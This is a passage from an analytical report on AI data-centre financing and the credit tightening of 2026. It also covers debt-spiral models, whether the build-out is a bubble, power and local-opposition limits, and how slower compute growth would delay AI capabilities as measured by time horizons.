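In late 2026, the chain would probably have stopped at the first step, because other customers were waiting for compute and the neocloud could have rented the chips to one of them. The failure could spread only if demand were already weak or the data centre were unfinished, with nothing to rent out.

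Schmedders points out that investors could lose money even if borrowers make every payment. When S&P lowered its outlook for Meta from stable to negative on 30 October, it did the same for the debt of Hyperion and of another Meta site in El Paso, Texas. Different funds own most of each site, but both depend on Meta as their tenant. If Meta merely spent less, investors might mark down both projects' bonds and become less willing to finance the next project.

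CoreWeave has the same dependence on a smaller scale. Microsoft supplied about two thirds of its revenue in 2025, and one of its loans lasts about 24 months longer than the average customer contract backing it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times report that CoreWeave also signs building leases of 15 years or more and rents out the capacity for shorter periods. It therefore has to find new customers several times before those leases end.

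The final losses would fall on many kinds of investor. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and other private lenders hold the riskier parts of data-centre debt. These lenders include business development companies, which are funds that lend mainly to smaller firms. Some of these funds were already limiting withdrawals in autumn 2026. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, private credit funds and electricity companies. That figure includes loans to sound companies and isn't an estimate of losses. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, worried that investors who cannot tell where the risk lies will sell more widely when market sentiment changes. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also warned that damage to one AI company's profits could quickly affect others because AI companies invest in one another.

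### The credit tightening of 2026

Borrowing for AI reached a monthly record of $113 billion in June 2026 and fell to $23 billion in September. Morgan Stanley counted $466 billion in AI bonds and loans for the first nine months, more than twice the total for 2025, according to 高 in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来*.

A drop of 80 percent in three months sounds like a credit freeze, but June was exceptional. Minevich cites a total of nearly $236 billion by the end of May and a Morgan Stanley forecast of nearly $570 billion for the whole year. If all these figures belong to one series, they give the following averages:

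| Period in 2026 | Total | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| January to May | $236B | $47B |
| June | $113B | $113B |
| July and August | $94B | $47B |
| September | $23B | $23B |
| October to December (forecast) | $104B | $35B |

Issuance in July and August had returned to its earlier average, so September's was half the usual level, though not the lowest of the year. Morgan Stanley called the drop a pause rather than a retreat and gave three reasons: companies had borrowed early, new data centres faced obstacles such as permits, power and local opposition, and rising interest rates forced some projects to renegotiate.

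In September, no company issued investment-grade AI bonds in the United States, but SoftBank raised about $10 billion in high-yield bonds, which are riskier. If lenders had been refusing to finance AI, SoftBank should have had more trouble borrowing than Amazon or Microsoft. The hyperscalers therefore seem to have held off borrowing by choice, at least for a few weeks.

Some weaker borrowers' debt was hard to sell. *AI債務市場急凍* (吳, 2026) reports that banks including Santander and Jefferies struggled to sell investors an $18 billion loan for an Oracle data centre in New Mexico, and that traders quoted the loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Buyers worried about construction delays, the site's power supply and Oracle's growing debts. S&P had cut Oracle's rating in July to BBB−, the lowest investment grade. After one more cut, some investors could no longer hold its bonds.

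In October, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 rose above 16 percent. A bond's yield is the yearly return to somebody who buys it at today's price and receives every payment. CoreWeave does not pay 16 percent on its existing debt, but a new unsecured loan could cost that much. Minevich cites a Reuters figure of nearly 63 percent for the chance of default within five years. Such figures usually come from market prices, and a rough calculation from the yield gives the same result. Ten-year government bonds yielded about 5 percent, so buyers wanted an extra 11 percentage points. If they expected to lose 60 cents on the dollar in a default, those 11 points would cover a default risk of 18 percent a year (11 ÷ 60), or about 63 percent over five years. Investors also want a reward for taking risk, so their actual estimate was probably lower. The default figure is therefore not independent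 evidence of CoreWeave's risk beyond the yield.

The largest companies could still raise large sums. On 26 October, Meta announced a $95 billion offering to fund AI, including about $60 billion in new nonvoting shares (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*). Selling shares dilutes existing owners but adds no fixed payments, which helps Meta withstand a bad year. S&P still lowered its outlook on Meta four days after the announcement because it expected high spending, limited income from AI and negative cash flow to persist.

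Borrowing continued in November, but under worse conditions. By mid-November, companies that supply the AI boom had lost $4.2 trillion of stock market value since June. In the Fed's autumn survey of 23 financial firms and advisers, 87 percent named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in May. Nscale, a British neocloud preparing to sell shares in New York, disclosed a six-month loss of $1.02 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*). It had contracts worth $103.4 billion with Microsoft and Anthropic, but no committed financing for the $44.6 billion Anthropic project.

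By late November, one estimate of AI borrowing in 2026 had reached $599 billion, already above Morgan Stanley's full-year forecast, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The Fed's figure was over $680 billion by October. The totals differ because sources differ on which borrowers and deals they count as AI, and the Fed leaves out some private placements, but all of them show a record year. AI's share of new investment-grade debt from non-financial companies rose from under 6 percent in 2023 to about 31 percent in 2026.

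### When debt turns a slowdown into a bust

The chip-cycle models show how an industry can build too much even when it borrows nothing. Grasselli and Nguyen-Huu (2016), in *Inventory growth cycles with debt-financed investment*, add debt. They model a whole economy with firms, banks and households, in which firms produce what they expect to sell plus whatever they want to add to their stocks. If sales disappoint, unsold goods pile up, and firms have to finance those as well as their new equipment:

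new borrowing = investment + increase in inventories − profit after wages and interest

The simplest version with debt comes from the economist Steve Keen and leaves out inventories and prices. The ratio of debt to yearly output, d, changes at this rate:

debt ratio: d′ = κ − π − g·d

profit: π = 1 − ω − r·d

growth: g = κ/ν − δ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ | Investment as a share of output, which rises with profit |
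| π | Profit after wages and interest, as a share of output |
| ω | Wages as a share of output |
| r | Interest rate |
| g | Growth rate of output |
| ν | Capital needed for one unit of yearly output |
| δ | Share of capital that wears out each year |

Debt rises when firms invest more than their profits, but growth in output makes the existing debt easier to carry. Suppose ν is 3, δ is 5 percent, and both output and debt start at 100. In a slowdown, firms earn less and cut their investment by a third:

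| | Normal year | Slowdown | Slowdown at 15% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before interest | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Interest | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Investment | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| New borrowing | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Output after a year | 105 | 101.7 | 101.7 |
| Debt after a year | 105 | 105 | 115 |
| Debt as a share of output | 100% | 103% | 113% |

In all three cases, firms invest exactly what they earn before interest, so they borrow only to pay the interest, and their debt grows at the interest rate. In the normal year, output grows at the same rate and the debt ratio stays level. In the slowdown, output grows more slowly than debt, so the ratio rises even though firms have cut their spending. Interest then takes a larger share of income the next year, so firms invest less and growth slows again.

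An economy can escape this spiral after a small shock. Unemployment holds down wages, profits recover, and the debt ratio returns to normal. After a large enough shock, the debt ratio keeps rising without limit while employment falls towards zero. The economy can become trapped in this collapse if growth at very low profits is below the interest rate. In the example, this happens when investment is below 30 percent of output, and firms with heavy losses are unlikely to invest more than that. A collapse is therefore nearly always possible in the model, and whether it happens depends on the size of the shock and of the existing debt.

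In the versions with inventories, firms that revise their sales forecasts and stocks quickly make the economy less stable, because they overreact to each change in demand. Prices that respond quickly to a gap between expected and actual sales make it more stable. If the same holds for AI chips, discounts in a downturn would help to clear unsold stock before producers cut output too far. Data centres have no inventory to act as a buffer, because they cannot store unrented hours of computing and sell them later.

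Grasselli and Nguyen-Huu also find that the endless rise in debt disappears once they add inventories and let household wealth and prices affect demand. Consumers spend part of their wealth, which pushes up prices and shrinks the debt ratio. A severe slump is still possible, but with finite debt. The AI industry cannot rely on rising prices to shrink its debt ratio, because better chips keep lowering the price of what it sells.

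Banks in the model lend without limit at a fixed interest rate, and nobody defaults. Real lenders charge more or stop lending long before debt becomes infinite, so a real crisis would come sooner and at a lower level of debt. The model also describes one economy with one product. For AI, it is most useful for identifying a warning sign, which is debt growing faster than the income available to service it.

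### Is it a bubble?

The build-out is a bubble if its investors are counting on more income than AI users will ever pay. Nobody can yet observe how much users will pay, so people who call it a bubble and people who disagree both argue from indirect evidence.

One argument against a bubble is that customers already want the computing power. Amazon's cloud business says it is sold out into 2028, according to *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026), published by the markets website Second Order by TKN. Rising rents and unmet demand for tokens also suggest strong demand. In the telecoms boom, by contrast, companies laid fibre long before anybody needed it. Mark Zandi, chief economist at the rating agency Moody's, considers the AI industry resilient overall because its profits are strong and its revenue is growing fast.

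The main buyers also have little debt for their size. Morgan Stanley puts the debt of the stronger hyperscalers at 1.3 times their yearly earnings, or 0.4 times after subtracting their cash. It argues that high interest rates barely affect them because they expect good returns, and that borrowing still costs them less than selling shares. Goldman Sachs notes that the extra yield on safe corporate bonds, including technology companies' bonds, is still near its lowest since 2000.

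Sceptics' first concern is how long the investment will take to pay back. The consultancy Gartner projects a $4.9 trillion gap through 2030 between AI revenue and what data-centre owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. S&P expects the hyperscalers' cash flow to recover only in 2029, when many chips bought in 2025 will be near the end of their most productive years. 刘彦君, a managing director at S&P, said AI's progress is real but investment may have outpaced demand.

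Full data centres are weaker evidence than they appear that the build-out will pay off, because some of their largest customers pay with investors' money. A developer that spends $10 billion from investors on compute fills as many servers as one that spends $10 billion earned from its users, but only for as long as investors keep funding it. Nvidia's and SK Hynix's revenues come from the hyperscalers' spending, so they cannot show that this spending will pay off. Low bond yields show only that lenders are confident, as they were before earlier busts.

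The hyperscalers have low debt, but they account for only part of the build-out. The six largest companies, including Oracle, took on about $254 billion of the $466 billion borrowed in the first nine months of 2026. Most of the other borrowers have smaller cash reserves and depend on the same few customers. AI infrastructure made up 20 percent of new high-yield bonds in 2026, up from 5 percent in 2025. Even among the hyperscalers, S&P reports that Amazon and Meta are close to the debt levels at which it would downgrade them.

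The evidence suggests that a loss of confidence would slow the strongest hyperscalers' expansion without bankrupting them, because they could cut spending to what their own businesses earn and remain profitable. Neoclouds and developers don't have that option. Zandi thinks AI could be the first part of the economy to get into trouble if interest rates stay this high for more than a quarter or two, and many investors seem to agree, judging by CoreWeave's bonds.

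If a neocloud went bankrupt, a new owner could keep running its chips, so the loss of computing power would come from projects that nobody finishes. Parekh reports that Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips online in August and plans for nearly 500,000, so about 95 percent of its planned computing power still depended on future construction and financing.

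## From less compute to slower AI progress

A cancelled data centre delays AI development only if its chips would have gone into making better models and the developer has no other way to improve them. The length of the delay depends on how fast compute would otherwise have grown, so studies start from the existing trend in compute.

### The trend to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned and which appeared in September 2025, extends the growth of AI's main inputs to the end of the decade. The compute used to train the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that continues, the largest model of 2030 will take about 10^29 operations to train, roughly 1,000 times as many as the largest of 2025. Epoch AI looked for limits that might stop this growth sooner:

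| Input | Growth per year | Needed by 2030 | Epoch AI's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2.3-fold (all installed compute) | Much larger clusters | Production can keep growing |
| Power | 2.1-fold (largest training run) | About 10 GW for one run | Hard at one site, easier across several |
| Data | 2.7-fold (training text) | More than people have publicly written | AI-generated data, images and video can fill the gap |
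| Money | 2- to 3-fold (cost of training a leading model) | Hundreds of billions of dollars in hardware | Justified if AI revenue keeps growing as fast |

None of these looked like a clear obstacle before 2030. Epoch AI considered investment the largest uncertainty, because investors have to keep believing that better models will earn back their cost. It named three developments that could plausibly break the trend: investors or governments turning against rapid growth, shortages of chips or energy, and AI taking over much of AI research. The last would probably speed progress up, while the other two would slow it.

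The projection also can't hold indefinitely, because the compute used in training runs is growing faster than the stock of chips. In 2025 the largest run used about 2.5 percent of the world's AI compute while it lasted, which Epoch AI notes leaves room to grow. But if runs stay the same length and their compute grows fourfold a year while the stock grows 2.3-fold, that share reaches 40 percent by 2030. Even if the stock keeps growing at its latest rate of 2.6-fold a year, one run would need more than a fifth of all AI compute by 2030. Growth in training compute would then have to slow within a few years, even without a disruption.

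### The largest sites, forecast and built

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected public data on 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. They estimate that these contained 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power. To measure growth at the top, they used the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, about equally from using more chips and from using faster ones. Hardware costs grew 1.9-fold and power needs doubled. Pilz and colleagues then extended these rates from the record holder of March 2025, xAI's Colossus:

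| | March 2025 | June 2026 | June 2028 | June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 200,000 | 300,000 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| H100-equivalents | 200,000 | 500,000 | 3 million | 20 million |
| Power | 300 MW | 600 MW | 2 GW | 9 GW |
| Hardware cost | $7B | $14B | $50B | $200B |

So far, companies have built slightly faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus site reached 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026. In November, the largest site by power was the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts, or about 1,240 with cooling and other overhead.

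Applying Pilz and colleagues' growth rates directly to Colossus gives about 600,000 H100-equivalents for May and 950 megawatts for November. The largest sites are only 25 to 30 percent above these values, which is within the uncertainty of the power estimates. Those estimates are right to within a factor of 1.4 about 80 percent of the time. The gap to the published forecasts for June 2026 looks much larger because Pilz and colleagues rounded their numbers down. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the database covers about 46 percent of the world's AI compute, so it may be missing a larger site, which would put the record further ahead of the forecast.

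Individual sites have been late. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. In November 2026, Colossus 2 ranked second by power, and its full capacity was due in 2027.

The lead over the forecast may not last. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2.7 gigawatts, including overhead, in the second quarter of 2028, almost exactly on trend. Unless another company starts a larger project and finishes it quickly, the record would grow about 1.7-fold a year until 2028 instead of doubling.

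Spending has kept growing too. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft raised their combined capital spending by 84 percent in 2025, to $413 billion. Its figure of $600–700 billion for 2026 would mean slower growth, but TrendForce later forecast faster growth.

Training runs had probably fallen behind by early 2026, though not for lack of chips. Growth in compute therefore does not translate directly into larger runs.

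### Power and places to build

Pilz and colleagues expected power to become the main constraint on AI supercomputers. They thought a 2-gigawatt system was feasible by 2028, but a 9-gigawatt site in 2030 would need as much electricity as nine nuclear reactors produce. Developers can avoid needing that much power in one place by spreading a training run across several sites, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5.

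Spreading data centers out makes it easier to find sites but doesn't reduce the total power they need. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts would be about 25 percent of Japan's generating capacity, 50 percent of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. The United States and China could supply 30 gigawatts more easily, so if local opposition blocks sites in the United States, few other countries could replace them all.

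Developers request grid connections for far more capacity than they will build. In August 2026, the queue in Texas held about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and data centres accounted for about 90 percent of it (Raman, 2026, *Half of US data center pipeline is stalled*). That is about 19 times the power needed for all the AI chips sold worldwide by September 2025, including overhead. Some applicants are considering several sites, so the queue may count the same project more than once, as inflated chip orders do. Developers may build only about a third of the capacity they have announced in the United States, according to one estimate (EconoTimes, 2026, *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity*).

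Real projects are also running late. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported in July that as much as half of the capacity due that year could be delayed. Raman cites a Bloomberg analysis that gives the same share for all planned American data centres, but counts projects at risk of either delay or cancellation. Because a three-month delay and a cancellation have very different effects on compute, this figure is a poor guide to how much compute is at stake. The causes include shortages of transformers, switchgear and skilled workers. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, adds that local opposition now threatens even large technology companies' projects.

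That opposition showed in the elections of 3 November 2026. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and went against the industry on all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four of its communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, about a fortieth of what New Carlisle's hardware can draw, and five banned data centres altogether. A community in Wisconsin now requires a public vote on any development that costs more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

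A statewide ban would be much harder for developers to avoid than a town's ban, which they can often get around by building in the next county. In an October poll, 71 percent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had called for a moratorium until the state legislature could pass restrictions. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) cites an estimate from the analytics firm Orennia that the elections put 191 gigawatts of planned capacity at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. If developers would have built only 35 percent of that without the new risk, about 67 gigawatts are at stake, which would still be several times what AI data centres used in 2025.

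Chip supply, rather than power, probably limited the world's total compute in 2026. If power had been the limit, chips would have piled up and buyers would have ordered fewer, but buyers still wanted more than the factories could make. The November votes mainly affect projects that have not started, and large data centres take one to four years to build. The votes should therefore have their greatest effect from about 2028, when new memory and wafer factories are due to ease the chip shortage. The main limit on compute could then shift from chips to electricity and building permits.

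### How slower compute growth affects what AI can do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI's abilities. It measures those abilities by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes with a given reliability. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, its 50 percent time horizon is two hours. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

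Their model contains two equations:

time horizon: Y = F(A·C)

better algorithms: A′ ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | Time horizon |
| C | Compute used to train the model |
| E | Compute used for experiments |
| A | Efficiency of the algorithms (A′ is its rate of change) |
| λ | How strongly extra experiments speed up progress |
| β | How quickly further improvements get harder to find |
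| F | How effective compute translates into time horizon |

The equation for algorithms resembles GATE's, except that progress depends on compute for experiments instead of research spending. Its growth rate, A′/A, is proportional to A^(−β)·E^λ. Steady progress requires this expression to stay constant, so in the long run A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experiments also keep fixed shares of the compute used for research and development, the two equations combine into one:

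growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in research compute

Here γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon when training compute rises by 1 percent and the algorithms stay the same. Growth is measured in doublings per year, so halving compute growth means going from fourfold a year (two doublings) to twofold (one doubling). Time horizons would then double every 14 months instead of every seven.

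Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, doubling training compute multiplies the time horizon by 2^0.454, or 1.37. Doubling experiment compute eventually multiplies it by another 1.35 through better algorithms. The combined factor is 1.85, and nearly half of the effect comes from experiments.

The model requires γ to stay constant as compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because each contains models of different sizes that use nearly the same algorithms. A single value of γ explained about 91 percent of the variation in time horizons within each family and benchmark, or 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training compute. However, the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. They call the evidence consistent with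 their theory but not decisive, since it comes from only two families.

### The size of the delay

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030, which the technology news site The Information reported in September 2025. In their projection, compute grows at about its previous rate until roughly 2028, then more slowly. After 2030, it keeps growing at the rate forecast for 2029–30. They assume that computation per dollar improves as fast as it did from 2018 to 2025.

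| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown:

delay = years from the slowdown to the milestone on the old trend × (old growth rate ÷ new growth rate − 1)

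For example, suppose growth slows at the start of 2028:

| Milestone on the old trend | Growth rate halves | Growth rate falls to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Start of 2029 | 2030 | 2032 |
| Start of 2031 | 2034 | 2040 |

The four-year delay for one-month tasks therefore implies a severe slowdown. If the old trend would have reached those tasks one or two years after growth slowed, growth must have fallen to between a fifth and a third of its old rate.

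A temporary halt in compute growth delays AI progress much less than a permanent slowdown. If compute stops growing for a year and then resumes its old growth rate, every later milestone comes about a year late, regardless of its difficulty. The delay may be slightly shorter because algorithms keep improving for some months on the existing compute. It shrinks further if factories later make up the lost deliveries.

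Whitfill and colleagues call their scenario mainly illustrative, and events have not yet tested it. OpenAI's compute spending was still growing fast in late 2026, which is consistent with the forecast because it has no slowdown before 2028. The forecast dates depend on the models available in 2025, so the length of the delay is more useful than the dates.

A four-year delay is about as large as the difference that a forecaster's modelling choices can make. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that changes to its model moved the middle forecast for the full automation of coding by three to five years. Most of that shift came from modelling automated AI research differently, and less came from new evidence.

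### Can better algorithms make up for missing chips?

The delay would be shorter if researchers could keep finding better algorithms without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, though their 95 percent interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. If algorithms kept improving at 3.5-fold a year whatever happened to chips, and training compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year, halving the growth rate of training compute would slow progress by 27 percent instead of 50 percent.

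That is probably too optimistic, because researchers need to test their ideas. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and finding out takes many chips. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which algorithmic progress depends on both researchers and experiments. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. In that version, if this continued while the growth of compute halved, time horizons would grow about 45 percent more slowly. A shortage of money would also limit hiring, which would bring the figure back towards 50 percent.

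METR was more hopeful in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon. It expected limits on compute to slow progress somewhat and extra work on algorithms to make up for part of the loss. It also considered substantial automation of AI research likely once time horizons reach tens of hours. That automation would help more if progress is held back by a shortage of ideas than by a shortage of chips to test them.

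The most extreme case is a software-only singularity, in which AI would improve its own software so quickly that the supply of hardware hardly mattered. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that compute for experiments limits progress, so their forecast is not evidence against it. If it began before the compute slowdown, their estimated delays would no longer apply.

The delay could also be longer than they estimate. When they assumed that the gains from extra compute shrink as models grow, as the levelling-off in their data suggests, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. Under that assumption, each milestone needs more compute, and more of that increase has to come during the period of slow growth. They tested this on the same two model families, so the seven-year figure is weak evidence too.

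Growth in training compute may also slow because training runs stop getting longer. The duration of the largest runs grew 1.4-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, adding to the growth from larger computing systems. Pilz and colleagues calculate that the largest runs would last about 16 months by 2030 at that rate. A run that long makes little sense, because a competitor could start later with better chips and algorithms and still finish first. Epoch AI cites reports that training runs have already settled at around two months. Without longer runs, computing systems have to grow faster to keep training compute on its old trend.

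### Moving chips from users to research

Large developers use most of their compute for inference, or running finished models for users. Epoch AI's 2025 report puts inference at 60 to 80 percent, based on published accounts of spending and energy use. The split between training and inference varies by company and is hard to measure. OpenAI reportedly spent similar amounts on each, while Meta used about 20 percent of its AI compute for large training clusters and did not make clear how it divided the rest.

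Training the final model takes only a small part of research compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that it takes a tenth and experiments take the rest. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the performance the largest training runs needed. A developer short of chips could therefore protect its most important training run for a long time by cutting experiments or service to users.

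Suppose a developer uses 70 percent of its compute for users and 30 percent for research, and new chips stop arriving. If it halves the compute for users, research gets 65 percent, or 2.2 times as much as before. That equals about ten months of growth at the normal rate of 2.5-fold a year. But the developer can't repeat the move, and it may lose much of the revenue that would pay for its next chips. Epoch AI expects that shifting compute like this could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another one or two years after a developer's total compute starts growing more slowly.

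With more efficient inference, the developer could free the same chips without turning users away. If each answer took half as much compute and people asked for the same number of answers, the developer could again move 35 percent of its compute to research. But lower costs usually increase use, and demand for AI's output has been growing faster than the capacity to supply it. Much of the freed compute would probably go to more users, longer answers or agents that work for longer.

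Developers can also use more compute in training to get a model that needs less for each answer. In an example from Epoch AI, a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. It could get the same results with 10 units for each, which would cut its total from 101 to 20. The saving is this large only because the original split was so uneven. A developer that already uses 30 percent of its compute for training and 70 percent for inference would save only about 8 percent from the same trade-off.

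The cause of a compute shortage also affects whether a developer protects its research. If chips stop arriving but investors still have money, the developer can accept lower revenue for a while to stay ahead of its rivals. If investors withdraw, it needs paying customers to survive and has to cut research. Epoch AI describes such a downturn, with companies pulling back from training and concentrating on cheaper inference. The same loss of compute would therefore delay better models for longer if it came from investors withdrawing than if it came from a lack of chips.

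### Who would lose access first

Researchers have not measured who loses access first in a compute shortage, but prices and contracts give some indication. Companies that own their chips can keep using them. Customers with long contracts should keep their access until the contracts expire, unless the supplier fails. Anyone who rents for short periods has to pay the current price, which rises in a shortage. A developer that has to cut off some of its users loses the least revenue by cutting off those who pay nothing.

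University researchers are probably among the most exposed to a compute shortage. In data from Pilz and colleagues, the share of AI supercomputer performance owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent in 2019 to 15 percent in 2025. Universities can still rent chips from cloud companies, but using more than a few thousand, even briefly, can cost more than an academic budget allows. Their share of large AI models also fell, from about 65 percent in 2012 to 10 percent in 2023. These declines happened while the total supply of compute was growing quickly, so rising prices in a shortage would probably reduce universities' share further.

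This would hardly slow the leading companies at first, since they do most of the large-scale work themselves. It would do more harm to independent testing of their models, which academic researchers have traditionally helped with. Smaller developers that release their models for others to run would also be in a weak position. Their users pay for most of the inference, so these developers have few chips of their own to move into research.

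## A small joint model worked through with numbers

A model must include chips, compute and capital to trace a shock from a factory or a lender to the stock of compute. Only one model from 2025 or 2026 appears to include all three, and it was built to answer a different question. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) ask whether AI could improve itself so quickly that its abilities would become infinite in a finite time. They include chips, compute and capital because limits on these could rule that out.

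### A published model with all three parts

The economic part of their model, slightly simplified, contains these rules:

borrowing: F ≤ λ·K

order backlog: q′ = ι − μ·q

compute: C′ = μ·q − s − Γ

price: p = p₀·(1 + β·Q^η)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F | New borrowing per year |
| K, λ | Capital, and the most a company may borrow per dollar of it |
| q, ι | Orders not yet delivered, and new orders per year |
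| μ | Rate at which the backlog turns into working compute |
| C, s, Γ | Compute, its yearly losses, and adjustment costs |
| p, p₀ | Price of compute, and its price when there are hardly any orders |
| Q, β, η | Worldwide orders, and two constants that set how steeply they raise the price |

If μ is 2 per year, an order waits half a year on average. When orders stop, deliveries fall gradually, reaching 14 percent of their old level after a year. The borrowing rule can make a bad year worse. With λ at 0.3, a company with $100 billion of capital may borrow up to $30 billion a year, but if losses shrink its capital to $80 billion, the limit falls to $24 billion.

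Jafari and colleagues show that under these rules capital can grow at most exponentially, and that in the long run compute cannot grow faster than chip factory capacity. They derive these limits without simulating any particular path, and they do not fit the model to chip industry data. The growth of factory capacity is a fixed input, so a cancelled order never leads to fewer factories later. The model has the parts needed to study a bust, but they do not use it for that purpose.

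Other recent models lack one of the parts. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, treats AI investment as a contest for a few dominant positions. Each company invests to improve its own chances, partly at its rivals' expense, so together they invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, or about three times where demand is less elastic. In a bust, indebted companies have to sell specialised hardware cheaply. In this model, these problems result from competition and debt rather than chip supply.

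Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, model a stock of AI capital that grows and depreciates, but assume that financing adjusts without friction. They start from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which they expect to rise from $226 billion in 2024 to $1.09 trillion in 2027. For that spending to be worthwhile, AI must have become about 2.7 times as productive. This assumes that companies invest the efficient amount. In the simplest version of the model, the efficient capital stock is proportional to productivity, so if companies held 1.5 times that stock, the same spending would imply that AI had become only about 1.8 times as productive.

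### The rules of the sketch

A much smaller model is enough to show how the three parts interact. The following sketch is an illustration with round numbers, not a forecast:

additions = the smallest of (what factories can make, what sites can power, what buyers can afford)

stock at year's end = 0.7 × stock at year's start + additions

The stock loses 30 percent a year, which is GATE's default. Without a shock, it grows 2.25-fold a year, as in Dean's forecast for AI 2027.

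| Year | Stock at start | Lost | Added | Stock at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 155 | 225 |
| 2 | 225 | 68 | 349 | 506 |
| 3 | 506 | 152 | 785 | 1,139 |

A teaching calculator from Stanford also applies a "smallest of" rule, but to growth rates. If chip production grows by 45 percent a year and energy by 15 percent, it calculates that compute grows by 15 percent. That is correct only once energy is already scarce. If sites can power 200 chips and factories make 100, chip output can grow by 45 percent a year for about three years before the two limits meet at roughly 305. The sketch therefore compares quantities rather than growth rates.

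Now suppose something goes wrong in year 2:

| Year 2 | Added | Stock at end | Compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 349 | 506 | – |
| Additions cut by 20% | 279 | 437 | −14% |
| Additions stay at year 1's level | 155 | 313 | −38% |
| No additions | 0 | 158 | −69% |

With flat additions, the factories deliver as many chips as the year before. The stock still grows by 39 percent, but it ends up far below the baseline because the baseline requires more than twice as many chips. In all these cases, each 1 percent cut in the year's additions lowers the stock by about 0.69 percent, since new chips make up 69 percent of it at the end of the year. If a halt in Taiwan removed 62 to 90 percent of new AI chips for all of year 2, the stock would finish 43 to 62 percent below the baseline.

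### How a shortage hides a financial shock

So far it has made no difference whether chips or money ran out, but it matters once buyers can afford more units than are available. Suppose that in year 2 buyers have money for 453 units, 30 percent more than factories can make, and that sites could power 500.

| Case | Factories can make | Buyers can afford | Added | Stock at end | Unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
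| No shock | 349 | 453 | 349 | 506 | 105 |
| Budgets cut by 20% | 349 | 363 | 349 | 506 | 14 |
| Budgets cut by 40% | 349 | 272 | 272 | 430 | 0 |
| More factories, no shock | 453 | 453 | 453 | 611 | 0 |
| More factories, budgets cut by 20% | 453 | 363 | 363 | 520 | 0 |

A 20 percent cut leaves deliveries and the stock unchanged, because other buyers take the chips of those who drop out. But the queue shrinks from 105 units to 14, so another cut of just 4 percent would start to reduce deliveries. A 40 percent cut goes past that point and leaves the stock 15 percent lower.

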